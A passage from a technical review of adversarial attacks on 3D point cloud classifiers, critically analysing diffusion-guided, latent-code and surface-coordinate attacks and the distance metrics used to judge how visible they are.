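The attacks in the previous section alter a finished point cloud. Dai and Xiao's attack, 3DAdvDiff, intervenes while a diffusion model is still producing the shape. It runs a public shape-completion model normally for the first 800 of 1,000 denoising steps. In each of the last 200, it adds a classifier's gradient so that the points form an object the classifier misclassifies. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the diffusion model and needs only a fragment of a real object and at least one surrogate model.

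### The completion model

The diffusion model is PVD (point-voxel diffusion), from *3D Shape Generation and Completion through Point-Voxel Diffusion* (2021). A voxel is one cell of a 3D grid, and PVD's network processes the cloud both as points and as a grid. When the denoising network was PointNet++, which processes only points, the model generated no visible shapes, and a version that used only a grid generated noisy ones.

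The fragment's 200 points come from a depth image, which covers only the surfaces that one camera can see. PVD's network updates all 2,048 points at every step, and the program then restores the original 200.

The same fragment can lead to many completions. A view of a chair's back doesn't show whether the chair has arms, and different random starting points produce chairs with and without them. In one example, PVD completed a fragment of a sedan as a van. This helps an attacker, because only one of the plausible completions has to fool the classifier. The result is still a car mainly because each public PVD model learned from a single category, in this case cars.

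### The guided step

Classifier guidance began as a way of steering image generation. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, trace it to Dhariwal and colleagues, who shifted each denoising step in the direction that made a classifier more confident of the class they wanted. Adversarial guidance uses the same device to make a classifier less confident of the true class. In 3DAdvDiff, the guided step is

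$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,s,t)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\eta+a\,\beta_t\,\nabla_{x_t}J\big(f(x_t),y\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary completion step. In the third term, $f$ is the surrogate and $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class $y$. The guidance scale $a$ is 0.4.

Dai and Xiao print a minus sign before the last term. Taken literally, that would lower the loss and push the cloud towards its true class, so the formula above uses a plus sign to raise the loss.

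The factor $\beta_t$ comes from the way Gaussians combine. Suppose the attacker wants each step to favour clouds with a high loss, and so multiplies the probability of every outcome by $e^{aJ}$. Over a distance as short as one step, $J$ is close to a straight line with slope $g$. For a single coordinate, the product is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\beta_t}+a\,g\,x\Big)$$

which is again a Gaussian with variance $\beta_t$, but with its mean at $\mu+a\beta_t g$. That shift is the third term of the guided step. Since $J=-\log p(y)$, the weight $e^{aJ}$ equals $p(y)^{-a}$. At $a=0.4$, a cloud to which the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 1% gets about six times the weight of a cloud it classifies with certainty. The argument is only approximate here, partly because the surrogate learned from clean clouds and the guided steps feed it noisy ones.

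Each push is tiny compared with the noise added at the same step. For chairs, PVD's $\beta_t$ rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.01 over the 1,000 steps, so it is about 0.002 at step 200, where guidance begins (the steps count down). There, a gradient component of 1 moves a coordinate by 0.0008, while the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.046, about 55 times larger. The pushes add up over many steps, as the denoising corrections do.

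With these numbers, the per-step limit of ε = 0.16 also does little to restrict the attack, because a gradient component would have to reach about 190 before clipping had any effect. Dai and Xiao call their gradient "I-FGSM-like", which may mean that they use only its sign, although the printed formula has no sign function. If they do use only the sign, all 200 pushes on a coordinate would add up to less than 0.09.

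Dai and Xiao don't apply guidance in the early steps because the cloud is still too disorganised for it to be useful. By step 200, on PVD's schedule for chairs, each coordinate is roughly 0.9 times its value in a clean shape, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.44, so an object is present but badly blurred.

This design is somewhat at odds with the group's earlier work. In *AdvDiff*, which attacks image classifiers, Dai and colleagues criticise methods that insert PGD or I-FGSM gradients into a diffusion model, because such gradients change the generation process and can make the images worse. Their guided step instead raises the probability of a chosen wrong label, which they found more effective than only avoiding the right one. AdvDiff also computes a gradient at the finished image, uses it to adjust the starting noise, and runs the process again. 3DAdvDiff has neither feature, but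 its guidance term has the same form as AdvDiff's, scaled by the variance of the step, so the criticism may not fully apply. A targeted version on point clouds would be the obvious test, but Dai and Xiao concentrate on untargeted attacks.

*AdvDiff* also gives a reason to prefer diffusion models to older generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes its output in one pass from a short random vector, so an attacker has to perturb that vector directly. Dai and colleagues argue that this often produces an image that really does belong to the wrong class but is still counted as a successful attack. Guiding a diffusion model through many small changes to the full-size data is less likely to produce such an image.

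### Three changes to improve transfer and appearance

The basic version of 3DAdvDiff takes its gradients from PointNet alone. The full version, which Dai and Xiao call 3DAdvDiff<sub>ens</sub>, changes how it computes the gradient and which points it moves.

It first replaces the gradient at the full cloud with the average gradient over five random samples of the cloud. Each sample includes all 200 fixed points, and each free point has a 1/2 chance of being included. For example, the toy classifier from the previous section takes points at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and only the largest coordinate affects its score, so the ordinary gradient is (0, 0, 1). If each point has a 1/2 chance of being dropped, the third point sets the score in half of the samples, the second in a quarter (when it is present and the third is absent), and the first in an eighth. The average gradient is therefore (1/8, 1/4, 1/2),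 which is nonzero for the first two points as well.

Another classifier may well depend on those points, which is a plausible reason for the better transfer. Dai and Xiao instead justify the half-samples as a way to estimate the surrogate's uncertainty, by analogy with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the results. On average, about 58 of the 1,848 free points will be missing from all five half-samples, but the next denoising step draws new ones.

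The full version also pools three surrogates: PointNet, DGCNN and PRC, a 2022 classifier from a benchmark on corrupted point clouds. It adds up their raw scores, weighted by the share of clouds that each classifies correctly, and computes one loss from the total:

$$J_{\text{ens}}=-\log\Big[\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{3}w_n Z^{(n)}\Big)\Big]_y$$

Here $Z^{(n)}$ holds the scores of surrogate $n$ for every class, and the softmax turns the weighted sum into probabilities. The paper's text describes pooling raw scores, but the symbol in its formula stands for each network's probabilities, so anyone reproducing the attack has to choose between them. If a change to the point cloud raises the loss of both a network that processes points individually and one that links them to their neighbours, it is less likely to rely on a quirk of either network.

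Dai and Xiao justify the ensemble with a chart of how similar the classifiers are to one another, and conclude that gradients differ greatly between architectures. According to *Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Dai, 2025), the chart compares the networks' raw output scores for the same input. It does not measure gradients, though different outputs make different gradients likely.

Finally, to protect the shape's appearance, each guided step moves only the 200 free points with the highest saliency. The score of a point is the sum of the loss gradient over its three coordinates:

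$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}$$

Summing the gradient's components is an odd choice, since positive and negative components cancel. A point with gradient (3, −3, 0) scores 0 and is not moved, while one with gradient (1, 1, 1) scores 3, even though the loss is more sensitive to the first point. Rotating the object would also change the ranking. Using the gradient's length would avoid both problems.

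The limit of 200 points applies to each step separately. The attack recomputes the scores at every step, so over 200 guided steps it can push far more than 200 different points. The finished shape therefore differs from an unguided one in more than 200 places.

One run of the full attack proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the 200 points of the fragment and draw 1,848 random points.
2. Run 800 ordinary completion steps.
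3. In each of the last 200 steps, first denoise as usual. Then draw five half-samples, pass each through the three surrogates, and average the five gradients.
4. Score the free points, push the top 200 along the averaged gradient, and clip the push.
5. Keep the finished cloud only if the pooled surrogates misclassify it.

### What each change contributes

Dai and Xiao tested the resampling and the ensemble separately on ShapeNet chairs, but their averages are not comparable because they cover seven unseen classifiers when PointNet is the only surrogate and five when there are three surrogates. The table uses the same five classifiers for every version, and none of them supplies gradients in any version. PCT is a point transformer, and GDANet is a 2021 network built around geometric features.

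| Version (ASR, %) | PointNet++ | PointConv | CurveNet | PCT | GDANet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 60.6 | 23.5 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 21.9 |
| With resampling | 82.6 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |
| With ensemble | 70.8 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 45.3 | 54.3 | 65.2 |
| Full | 94.5 | 91.3 | 88.6 | 65.8 | 85.6 | 85.2 |

Most of the gain comes from resampling, which raises the mean success rate by 56 points with PointNet still the only surrogate. On CurveNet, the rate rises from 9.8% to 84.2%. The basic version's mean overstates how well it transfers, because more than half of the total comes from PointNet++, whose design is closest to PointNet's.

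The ensemble is also effective alone, but adding both it and the 200-point limit to resampling gains only 7 points. On PCT, this full version does slightly worse than resampling alone. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two additions. If the limit reduces transfer, the ensemble adds more than 7 points. Dai and Xiao tried limits from 100 points up to all 2,048 and report that restricting the points improves the shape without compromising the attack. All of these results are for one class and are averages over ten attacks, with no measure of spread.

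Dai and Xiao tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 half-samples, and found that using more improves transfer but makes generation much slower. They also varied the guidance scale from 0.1 to 0.8. A larger scale raises the success rate but degrades the shape.

### Running time

The full attack takes 60.8 seconds on average to generate one adversarial shape, compared with 1.1 seconds for PGD and 81.6 seconds for GeoA3. Most of that time goes to evaluating PVD's network 1,000 times and to the guided steps, which add 200 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 passes through the surrogates, each with a gradient.

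Dai and Xiao, in *Supplementary Materials for Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, cut this to 13.5 seconds by switching to DDIM, a sampling method that follows the same denoising path in fewer steps (here 200). The success rate barely changed, from 90.1% to 89.9%. These are probably transfer rates, although the caption labels them as white-box rates on PointNet. The main paper reports a white-box rate of 99.9% on PointNet, and 90.1% matches the full attack's average on the five unseen classifiers over chairs, airplanes and cars.

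### Generating the whole shape

Dai and Xiao also tried a variant that uses no fragment and generates all 2,048 points. On chairs, with PointNet as the only surrogate, its mean success on the five unseen classifiers in the table above was 27.5%, compared with 21.9% for the basic completion attack. Success rose from 8.9% to 22.5% on GDANet, but fell from 60.6% to 54.2% on PointNet++ and from 99.9% to 90.1% on PointNet itself.

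Generating a chair without real points to anchor it seems to help the attack transfer, but the chair is of lower quality. Its Hausdorff distance is about eight times that of the completion attack when both use the full set of improvements. A person would have more reason to doubt that the shape is a chair, so the extra success is harder to credit to the attack. Dai and Xiao attribute the lower success rate on PointNet to this variant's inability to choose among several views of an object.

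### Twenty views and a filter

In the completion attack, that choice comes from the filter described earlier, which keeps only the views that fool the surrogates. Dai and Xiao follow PVD's settings, which use 20 random camera positions around each object to produce 20 different 200-point fragments. So the attack most likely gets 20 attempts at each object, each with a different fragment and completion.

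This makes the 99.9% success rate on the surrogates nearly meaningless as a measure of the guidance. If each attempt fooled the surrogate only 30% of the time, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is $1-0.7^{20}$, or 99.9%. Attempts on the same object are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but this procedure would give a rate near 100% for a wide range of attacks. The paper also does not specify whether the rates on other classifiers count objects or saved views, or what happens to an object for which no view survives.

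The filter inflates the transfer rate more if it discards more shapes. Dai and Xiao don't report the pass rate, but the whole-shape variant is a rough guide, since it fooled PointNet 90.1% of the time without a choice of views. If completions pass the filter at a similar rate, the inflation is modest. Even if every discarded shape had failed on the unseen classifiers, the full attack's 85.2% would drop only to about 77%. However, the pass rate could be lower with three surrogates.

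The more serious gap is the lack of a control measuring how often the classifiers mislabel PVD's completions without guidance. Suppose one completion in ten looks so much like a sofa that every classifier labels it one. With 20 independent attempts per chair, 88% of chairs would yield at least one such shape. The filter would keep that shape, which a person might also call a sofa, and it would "transfer" to every other classifier without any adversarial gradient.

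The ablation suggests that this explanation is incomplete. If all versions used the same selection, the basic attack had 20 views and a PointNet filter but reached only 21.9%. Resampling raised the rate to 78.1% with the same filter, so that gain must come from the gradients. The evidence that gradients explain the ensemble's gain is weaker. A shape that three different networks mislabel is more likely to be truly ambiguous, so some of that gain may come from a stricter filter.

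A less obvious problem with the PGD comparison is that 3DAdvDiff has more clouds to choose from. PGD has to work from the one cloud in the dataset for each shape, while 3DAdvDiff can search 20 completions for what Dai and Xiao call the most vulnerable rotation. Filtering would hardly change PGD's transfer rate, because PGD fools PointNet on 99.8% of shapes at the first attempt and almost none of its clouds would be discarded. Dai and Xiao gave PGD the same gradient improvements, which raised its mean transfer rate on the five unseen classifiers from 9.3% to 25.0%. They conclude that the improvements have a limited effect without a diffusion model.

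That test covered the whole ShapeNet test set, while the full attack's 90.1% covers only three classes. The difference in classes probably doesn't explain the gap, because plain PGD does even worse on those three. The 20 views might explain some of it. A fairer test would start PGD from 20 unguided PVD completions of the same objects, with the same gradient improvements and the same filter. Any remaining advantage of 3DAdvDiff would then come from guiding the shape as it forms. There would be time for the extra PGD attempts, since about 55 PGD runs take as long as one diffusion run.

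### Large classes only

The attack works only for classes with enough examples to train a diffusion model. On ShapeNet, the attack is limited to the three classes that the public PVD models cover. For ModelNet40, Dai and Xiao trained PVD on the eight largest of the 40 classes, and the full attack averaged a 97.2% success rate on the five unseen classifiers. Dai and Xiao acknowledge that this need for data restricts the method on smaller datasets.

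Testing only on chairs and airplanes doesn't obviously inflate the results, because ordinary attacks do worst on large classes like these. But the choice doesn't fit well with the paper's own explanation, which attributes the classifiers' vulnerability to unbalanced training data and calls for more balanced training. The attacked classes have plenty of data, and no experiment compares a classifier trained on balanced data with one trained on the usual set.

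### Successors

The method has few direct successors. Dai's thesis of May 2025 repeats the method and its tables without new point cloud results, and none of its headings for future work mentions point clouds. Other groups working on transfer in 2025 mostly did not use diffusion. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) splits the cloud into random sub-clouds, an idea close to Dai and Xiao's half-samples, and combines this with weighted gradients and an adaptive step size. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) uses the medial axis, a kind of skeleton running through the middle of a shape, and includes a Mamba-type network among its targets. *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) uses the internal features that different classifiers compute. It lists three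 earlier transfer attacks, AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack, but not 3DAdvDiff.

The only other diffusion attack on point cloud classifiers from 2025 or 2026 appears to be by Zhao and colleagues. They guide the diffusion model with a latent code instead of a classifier's gradient.

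## Steering generation through a latent shape code

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that compresses a shape into a latent code and rebuilds the shape from it. The code may need only 128 numbers, which gives an attacker far fewer values to search than a point cloud's 3,072 coordinates. Most changes to the coordinates push points off the surface. If every code decodes to a plausible shape, an attacker who changes only the code should be able to fool a classifier without leaving stray points.

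The decoder learned from the codes of real shapes, so it isn't guaranteed to produce a plausible shape from a code far from all of them. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) describes a similar problem with image generators, in which drift builds up during an attack and makes the images less realistic. Even a plausible shape may belong to the wrong class. The codes between a chair and a sofa might all decode to clean pieces of furniture, but at some point a person would stop calling them chairs. So searching among codes may solve the problem of stray points but make label preservation harder.

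### ShapeAdv

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ShapeAdv*, encode a cloud $x$ as a code $z$ and then look for a nearby code $z'$ that minimises

$$g\big(G(z')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z-z'\rVert_2$$

Here $G$ is the decoder and $g$ is the Carlini-Wagner term described earlier, which reaches zero once the classifier gives the wrong label. The attack backpropagates through the classifier and the decoder to the 128 numbers of the code, so it is white-box.

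Naderi and Bajić point out that two clouds can be close in the latent space but very different as sets of points. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the distance between codes with the Chamfer distance between $x$ and $G(z')$. Another variant averages the Chamfer distances to the original and to its nearest training shapes of the same class, which steers the deformation towards variations found in real objects. In one example, it turned a chair with arms into an adversarial chair without arms. A person would still call the result a chair, so it is the kind of error the latent approach is meant to find.

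Every variant fooled PointNet 100% of the time, but the shapes changed a lot. In targeted attacks with the simpler of two decoders, the average Chamfer distance was 0.00856 when the attack limited the distance between codes and 0.00455 when it limited the Chamfer distance directly. AtlasNet, a decoder that assembles the surface from patches, kept more detail and reduced the distance to 0.00315. When Xiang and colleagues moved points individually, the distance was only 0.00015. Lee and colleagues call their deformations noticeable.

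They also ran the attacks through a filter that deletes outlying points, which fairly tests the claim about stray points. Success fell to 34.4% for the simple decoder with the code-distance limit and to 15.8% for the AtlasNet equivalent, compared with 10.0% for attacks that move points individually. The filter should barely change a shape with no stray points, so the drop may mean that these clouds contain some. Another possible explanation is that the term $g$ has no further effect once the label flips, which leaves the clouds right on the decision boundary, where almost any small change can restore the correct label.

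Attacks through the latent code transferred better than attacks that moved points directly, but part of that comes from the autoencoder alone. Clouds made to fool PointNet, using the simple decoder and the code-distance limit, fooled PointNet++ 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.9% for moved points. But encoding and decoding clean clouds cut PointNet++'s accuracy from 92.7% to 85.0%, so reconstruction alone makes the network misclassify at least 8% of the shapes it would otherwise get right. This could account for a third of the transfer rate. With AtlasNet the transfer rate was 13.6%, and reconstruction could account for half of it.

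### LG-GAN and surface coordinates

ShapeAdv runs a new optimisation for every shape. *LG-GAN* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a generative adversarial network to produce each adversarial cloud in a single pass. The network takes a cloud and a target label, encodes them as features and decodes those features into an adversarial cloud. An attacker can then choose a different target label for each shape without retraining the network. Zhou and colleagues tested it on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The main computation moves into training, which requires a classifier to fool, so generating attacks quickly doesn't make LG-GAN a black-box method.

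Some attacks keep to the surface without a generative model. They describe the surface in its own coordinates, much as latitude and longitude describe the Earth, and limit how far those coordinates may change. DPMA, from 2023, deforms a shape by stretching a flat parameter plane. A 2024 method maps the cloud onto a sphere or a plane and penalises changes there. Tang, Du and colleagues argue in *Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (2025) that one simple shape fits complicated objects poorly. A mug has a hole through its handle, so mapping it onto a sphere, which has no hole, must cause distortion.

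Their alternative divides the space around the object into tetrahedra. The position of a point inside a tetrahedron can be written as a weighted average of its four corners, with weights that add up to 1. A point at the centre has weights (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and moving it halfway to the first corner changes them to (⅝, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛). These weights are called barycentric coordinates. The attack minimises

$$L_{\text{mis}}+\lambda_1 D+\lambda_2\sum_{c}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert b_i-b_i'\rVert_2$$

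where $L_{\text{mis}}$ rewards misclassification, $D$ is an ordinary distance, and $b_i$ and $b_i'$ are the weights of point $i$ before and after the attack. The inner sum covers the $n_c$ points in cell $c$. Before the attack starts, the program splits the third of the cells with the highest combined score for curvature and density, then shifts the corners so that the points spread more evenly inside the cells.

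If the cells stay fixed during the attack, the penalty measures distance on a scale that varies from place to place. The same movement changes the weights more in a small cell than in a large one, so the penalty is larger for moving points in detailed areas. HiT-ADV, by contrast, hides its changes where the surface is complex. Tang and colleagues don't compare the two approaches. Because a tetrahedron encloses a volume, the penalty also doesn't specifically distinguish sliding along the surface from leaving it.

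The constraint shrinks the changes. At 100% success on PointNet, an iterative gradient attack had a Chamfer distance of 0.000404 without it and 0.000070 with it. The older sphere-or-plane constraint had a nearly equal Chamfer distance, 0.000075, and a smaller Hausdorff distance. On PointNet++, the older constraint also had the smaller Chamfer distance. A plain grid of cubes, without splitting or shifting, cut the Chamfer distance to 0.000110. Most of the benefit seems to come from using local coordinates at all, rather than from the particular lattice.

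### Borrowing the code of another class

Zhao and colleagues steer the denoising of a clean cloud with the code of a shape from another class, called the donor code, rather than searching for a code that fools the classifier.

The cloud still contains the original object at the start. Over 100 steps, the denoising network shifts the cloud towards the donor's class, while two losses limit how far it moves.

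The first is the density-aware Chamfer distance (DCD), which the attack minimises at each denoising step:

$$L_{\text{DCD}}=\frac12\Big[\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(1-\frac{e^{-\alpha\lVert x-\hat y\rVert}}{n_{\hat y}}\Big)+\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{y\in X'}\Big(1-\frac{e^{-\alpha\lVert y-\hat x\rVert}}{n_{\hat x}}\Big)\Big]$$

For each point $x$ of the cloud $X$, $\hat y$ is its nearest neighbour in $X'$, and $n_{\hat y}$ counts how many points of $X$ share that neighbour. The second sum swaps the roles of $X$ and $X'$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty grows with distance. DCD discourages clumps and gaps because it penalizes points that share a neighbour. If three points share a neighbour and lie exactly on it, each has a penalty of ⅔ under DCD but zero under the ordinary Chamfer distance.

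DCD is poor at pulling back a point that has already strayed, because the penalty on each point cannot exceed 1. With α = 50, for example, a point that shares its nearest neighbour with no other point has a penalty of 0.63 at a distance of 0.02 and 0.99995 at a distance of 0.2. At 0.2 the penalty has levelled off, and its pull on the point is about 8,000 times weaker than at 0.02.

The mean squared error (MSE) has the opposite behaviour:

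$$L_{\text{MSE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert X_i-X_i'\rVert_2^2$$

Its pull grows in proportion to the distance, so it acts most strongly on the worst outliers. It compares point $i$ of the original with point $i$ of the result, so both clouds must have the same number of points in the same order for the comparison to make sense. This suits a method that moves every point, but is harder to reconcile with the paper's description of adding adversarial points to the clean cloud.

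Zhao and colleagues write the full objective as $\lambda_1L_{\text{DCD}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{MSE}}$ but apply the losses in sequence, with DCD during denoising and MSE at the end. They tested the order on chairs, with PointNet++ as the target. DCD alone gave 73% success and a Hausdorff distance of 0.71. Putting MSE first gave 70% and 0.46, and putting it last gave 71% and 0.23. The success rates are too close to separate, but the drop in Hausdorff distance is expected from the formulas, since MSE can pull in stray points that DCD leaves behind.

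### Success rates

The results without a defence vary a good deal between experiments.

| Test | Target | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, against white-box and generative attacks | PointNet | 94.2% |
| | DGCNN | 95.2% |
| | PointConv | 94.5% |
| ModelNet40, against transfer attacks | PointNet++ | 86% |
| | CurveNet | 87% |
| | PointConv | 86% |
| ShapeNet chairs | PointNet++ / CurveNet | 70% / 64% |
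| ShapeNet airplanes | PointNet++ / CurveNet | 65% / 75% |
| ShapeNet benches | PointNet++ / CurveNet | 82% / 93% |
| Chairs, comparison of losses | PointNet++ | 70–73% |

PointConv has two reported success rates on the same dataset, 8.5 points apart, possibly because the settings differ. Zhao and colleagues used "1t" rounds of DCD optimisation for the comparison with transfer attacks, a number tied to the denoising step $t$, but chose 2t as their benchmark elsewhere. They also report that success falls as the rounds drop from 5t to 1t.

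The paper's formula for the success rate doesn't exclude shapes that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so these may account for several percentage points of each rate. It is also unclear which network the CurveNet results are for, because the paper's description fits the curve-based CurveNet but its citation is to a different network of the same name.

So "about 90%" is a fair summary of the ModelNet40 tests but too high for most of the ShapeNet tests. The figures for chairs and airplanes, the classes Dai and Xiao also attacked, are between 64% and 75%.

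### What the attacker needs to know

Zhao and colleagues claim to use no information from the target, but they also describe a query module. These statements can't both be true of the same experiment.

In the comparison with transfer attacks, the Chamfer distance is 0.017 and the Hausdorff distance 0.074 for all three targets. These identical values suggest that Zhao and colleagues made one set of clouds and tried it on all three networks, since queries to each target would probably have made the distances differ at least slightly. That would make 86–87% a true transfer result. There is no similar evidence that the 94–95% rates come from transfer alone. They might be higher because of queries or because of the number of DCD rounds.

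### What causes the misclassification

The printed objective doesn't include a classifier, a label or a donor. Both of its terms measure distance. If both compare the result with the original cloud, both are zero when the cloud is unchanged, so a perfect optimiser would return the original, which the target classifies correctly.

Leaving the classifier out isn't a fatal flaw in itself. *Geometric Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) attacks an autoencoder by minimising

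$$L_{\text{latent}}(z_Q,z_T)+\lambda\,L_{\text{distance}}(Q,S)$$

where $S$ is the clean cloud, $Q$ the altered one and $T$ a shape of another class. The first term pulls the code of $Q$ towards the code of $T$, and the second keeps $Q$ looking like $S$. Zhao and colleagues print two terms that hold the cloud in place and none that pulls it anywhere. The pull has to come from the denoising network, and the attack succeeds only if the optimisation stops before it has undone that network's work.

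The simplest explanation is that the donor code gives a chair some features of, say, a table, and the classifier responds to them. But denoising may also scatter the points in an unusual way that confuses classifiers whichever code is used, much as plain reconstruction did in ShapeAdv. A query module could also inflate the success rate by trying several donors and keeping whichever one worked, just as choosing among 20 views did for Dai and Xiao.

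Reported attack success rises with the number of rounds of DCD optimisation. If DCD simply pulled the cloud back towards the original, more rounds should weaken the attack. According to the paper, DCD keeps successive clouds consistent with each other. If the loss compares each cloud only with the one before it, it doesn't keep the result close to the original, and many small changes can add up to a large one.

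Three fairly small experiments could separate these explanations. One would repeat the attack with each shape's own code in place of the donor's. If most of the success remained, the donor would be irrelevant. Another would record which wrong label the classifier gives, because a real effect of the donor should produce the donor's class far more often than chance. A third would add random noise with the same Chamfer distance to measure how much of the success comes from the size of the change alone. There appears to be no public code or later version of the paper that settles the question.

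### Whether the shape keeps its label

The evaluation uses the success rate and two distances, none of which measures how a person would label the shape. The distances are also hard to interpret. The paper's formulas square them, and Zhao and colleagues scale each object to a unit cube, so a Chamfer distance of 0.017 would put a typical point about 13% of the object's width from the original cloud, and a Hausdorff distance of 0.074 would put the furthest point about 27% away. The same calculation gives about 3% for the "noticeable" ShapeAdv deformations. If the published numbers are instead unsquared distances, the typical change is under 2% of the width and could be hard to see.

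If the larger reading is correct, many labels would be doubtful, especially when the donor comes from a similar class. Of the three ShapeNet classes, benches have the highest attack success rates and also the largest Chamfer distance, 0.01, compared with 0.003 for airplanes. A bench that has moved towards a sofa, table or chair may have become one. Three classes are too few to establish a pattern, but asking a few people to label the adversarial benches would show directly whether they are still recognizable as benches.

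### The claim about an autopilot

The paper's experiments do not support its conclusion that the method attacked a "target autopilot system", caused the system to misjudge what it perceived, and worked across different scenes, lighting conditions and vehicle states. The experiments use CAD shapes from ModelNet40 and ShapeNet and classifiers that label one isolated object at a time. They include no vehicle, road scene, change of lighting or decision-making module.

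Elsewhere the same conclusion is more cautious. According to it, the adversarial shapes have "a certain degree of transferability", but they deform the object more than advanced white-box attacks do and take significant time to generate. The long generation time is hard to reconcile with the claim in the results section that the method has a lower time budget than ordinary gradient attacks.

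## Measuring how visible the change is

Most papers that call an attack imperceptible rely on one or two distances and a figure. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* measures perceptibility with the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, as do Zhao and colleagues. These distances take little computation and are easy to rank, but each name refers to several formulas, and every formula misses some kind of visible change.

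### Distances between matched points

If an attack only moves points, each altered point has a known original. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate:

$$\lVert X'-X\rVert_\infty=\max_i\,\max\big(|x_i'-x_i|,\;|y_i'-y_i|,\;|z_i'-z_i|\big)$$

The L∞ norm measures the largest change in any coordinate, so it is the same whether one point moves 0.16 along an axis or all of them do. The mean squared error (MSE), introduced as a loss in the previous section, averages the squared distance each point moves. It takes every point into account, but divides a single outlier's contribution by the number of points.

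Both measures depend on matching each original point to its counterpart in the altered cloud, so neither works when the attack adds or deletes points. They also count movement along the surface as heavily as movement off it, even though sliding a point across a tabletop changes only the spacing between points.

### Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

The Chamfer distance (CD) and Hausdorff distance (HD) compare each point with its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, so they need no matching. Measured from the altered cloud X′ to the original X, they are

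$$D_C(X'\to X)=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{y\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\lVert y-x\rVert_2^{\,q},\qquad D_H(X'\to X)=\max_{y\in X'}\min_{x\in X}\lVert y-x\rVert_2^{\,q}$$

with q = 1 for the unsquared versions and q = 2 for the squared ones. These are one-sided distances. A two-sided CD adds the same average measured from X to X′, and a two-sided HD takes the larger of the two maxima.

Authors differ on all of these choices. Wen and colleagues use a two-sided, squared CD but a one-sided HD. Nampoothiry and colleagues use a two-sided, unsquared CD. The survey by Naderi and Bajić sums the squared distances and makes averaging optional.

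Suppose a cloud of 1,024 points lies on a flat, level surface, with neighbours 0.05 apart. In case A, the attacker moves every point 0.01 straight up. In case B, the attacker moves only one point, 0.5 straight up. In case C, the attacker deletes 400 points, each with a surviving neighbour 0.05 away.

| Measure | A: all points move 0.01 | B: one point moves 0.5 | C: 400 points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
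| ℓ∞ norm | 0.01 | 0.5 | undefined |
| MSE | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | undefined |
| CD, altered to original, unsquared | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| CD, altered to original, squared | 0.0001 | 0.00024 | 0 |
| HD, altered to original, unsquared | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CD, original to altered, unsquared | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| HD, original to altered, unsquared | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A is about twenty times worse than B by the unsquared CD, but B is more than twice as bad as A by the squared CD, because squaring gives large distances more weight. The two-sided versions disagree in the same way. B is far worse than A by HD, whether or not it is squared, but B's HD would be the same if a hundred points had moved 0.5.

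Case C scores zero on every measure that starts from the altered cloud, because the surviving points have not moved. Only measures that start from the original cloud detect the missing points. In case B, however, those measures detect the 0.05-wide hole that the point left behind and miss the stray point 0.5 above the surface. The HD formula that Naderi and Bajić print runs from original to altered, although their text describes the reverse, so an outlier test coded from the printed formula will largely miss outliers.

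The CD also depends on the choice of formula. For case A, it is 0.01 if one-sided and unsquared, 0.02 if two-sided and unsquared, 0.0001 if one-sided and squared, and about 0.2 if two-sided, squared and summed without averaging. The largest of these values is about 2,000 times the smallest.

### Reading the numbers of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao and colleagues give formulas for CD and HD that use squared distances and measure only from the altered cloud to the original. They report values of 0.017 for CD and 0.074 for HD. As the previous section showed, these values correspond to a large deformation if they are squared and a fairly small one if they are not.

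The values are probably unsquared, judging by the paper's own baselines. One of them, the gradient attack PGD, uses ε = 0.32. If ε limits each coordinate, no point can move further than 0.32 × √3, or 0.554, so a squared distance can't exceed 0.307. PGD's reported HD goes up to 0.483, which is possible only if the distance is unsquared. (If ε limited each point's straight-line movement, no point could move further than 0.32, and neither a squared nor an unsquared distance could reach 0.483.) So the typical point probably ends up about 1.7% of the unit cube's width from the original cloud, and the furthest about 7.4%. For a chair one metre across, that is 1.7 and 7.4 centimetres.

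An average of 1.7% is close to what resampling alone would produce. For two independent samples of N random points from the same surface of area S, the expected distance from a point in one sample to its nearest neighbour in the other is about ½√(S/N). With 2,048 points and an area of 2, that is 0.016. A CD of 0.017 could therefore come from either an unchanged shape or a modest deformation.

Leaving out the distance from the original cloud to the altered one matters more for this attack than for a small perturbation. If denoising moved every point in a chair's legs up into the seat, the distance from the altered cloud to the original would be nearly zero, even though the chair would have no legs. The Drop-400 baseline, which deletes 400 points, would have a distance of exactly zero, but Zhao and colleagues report only its success rates.

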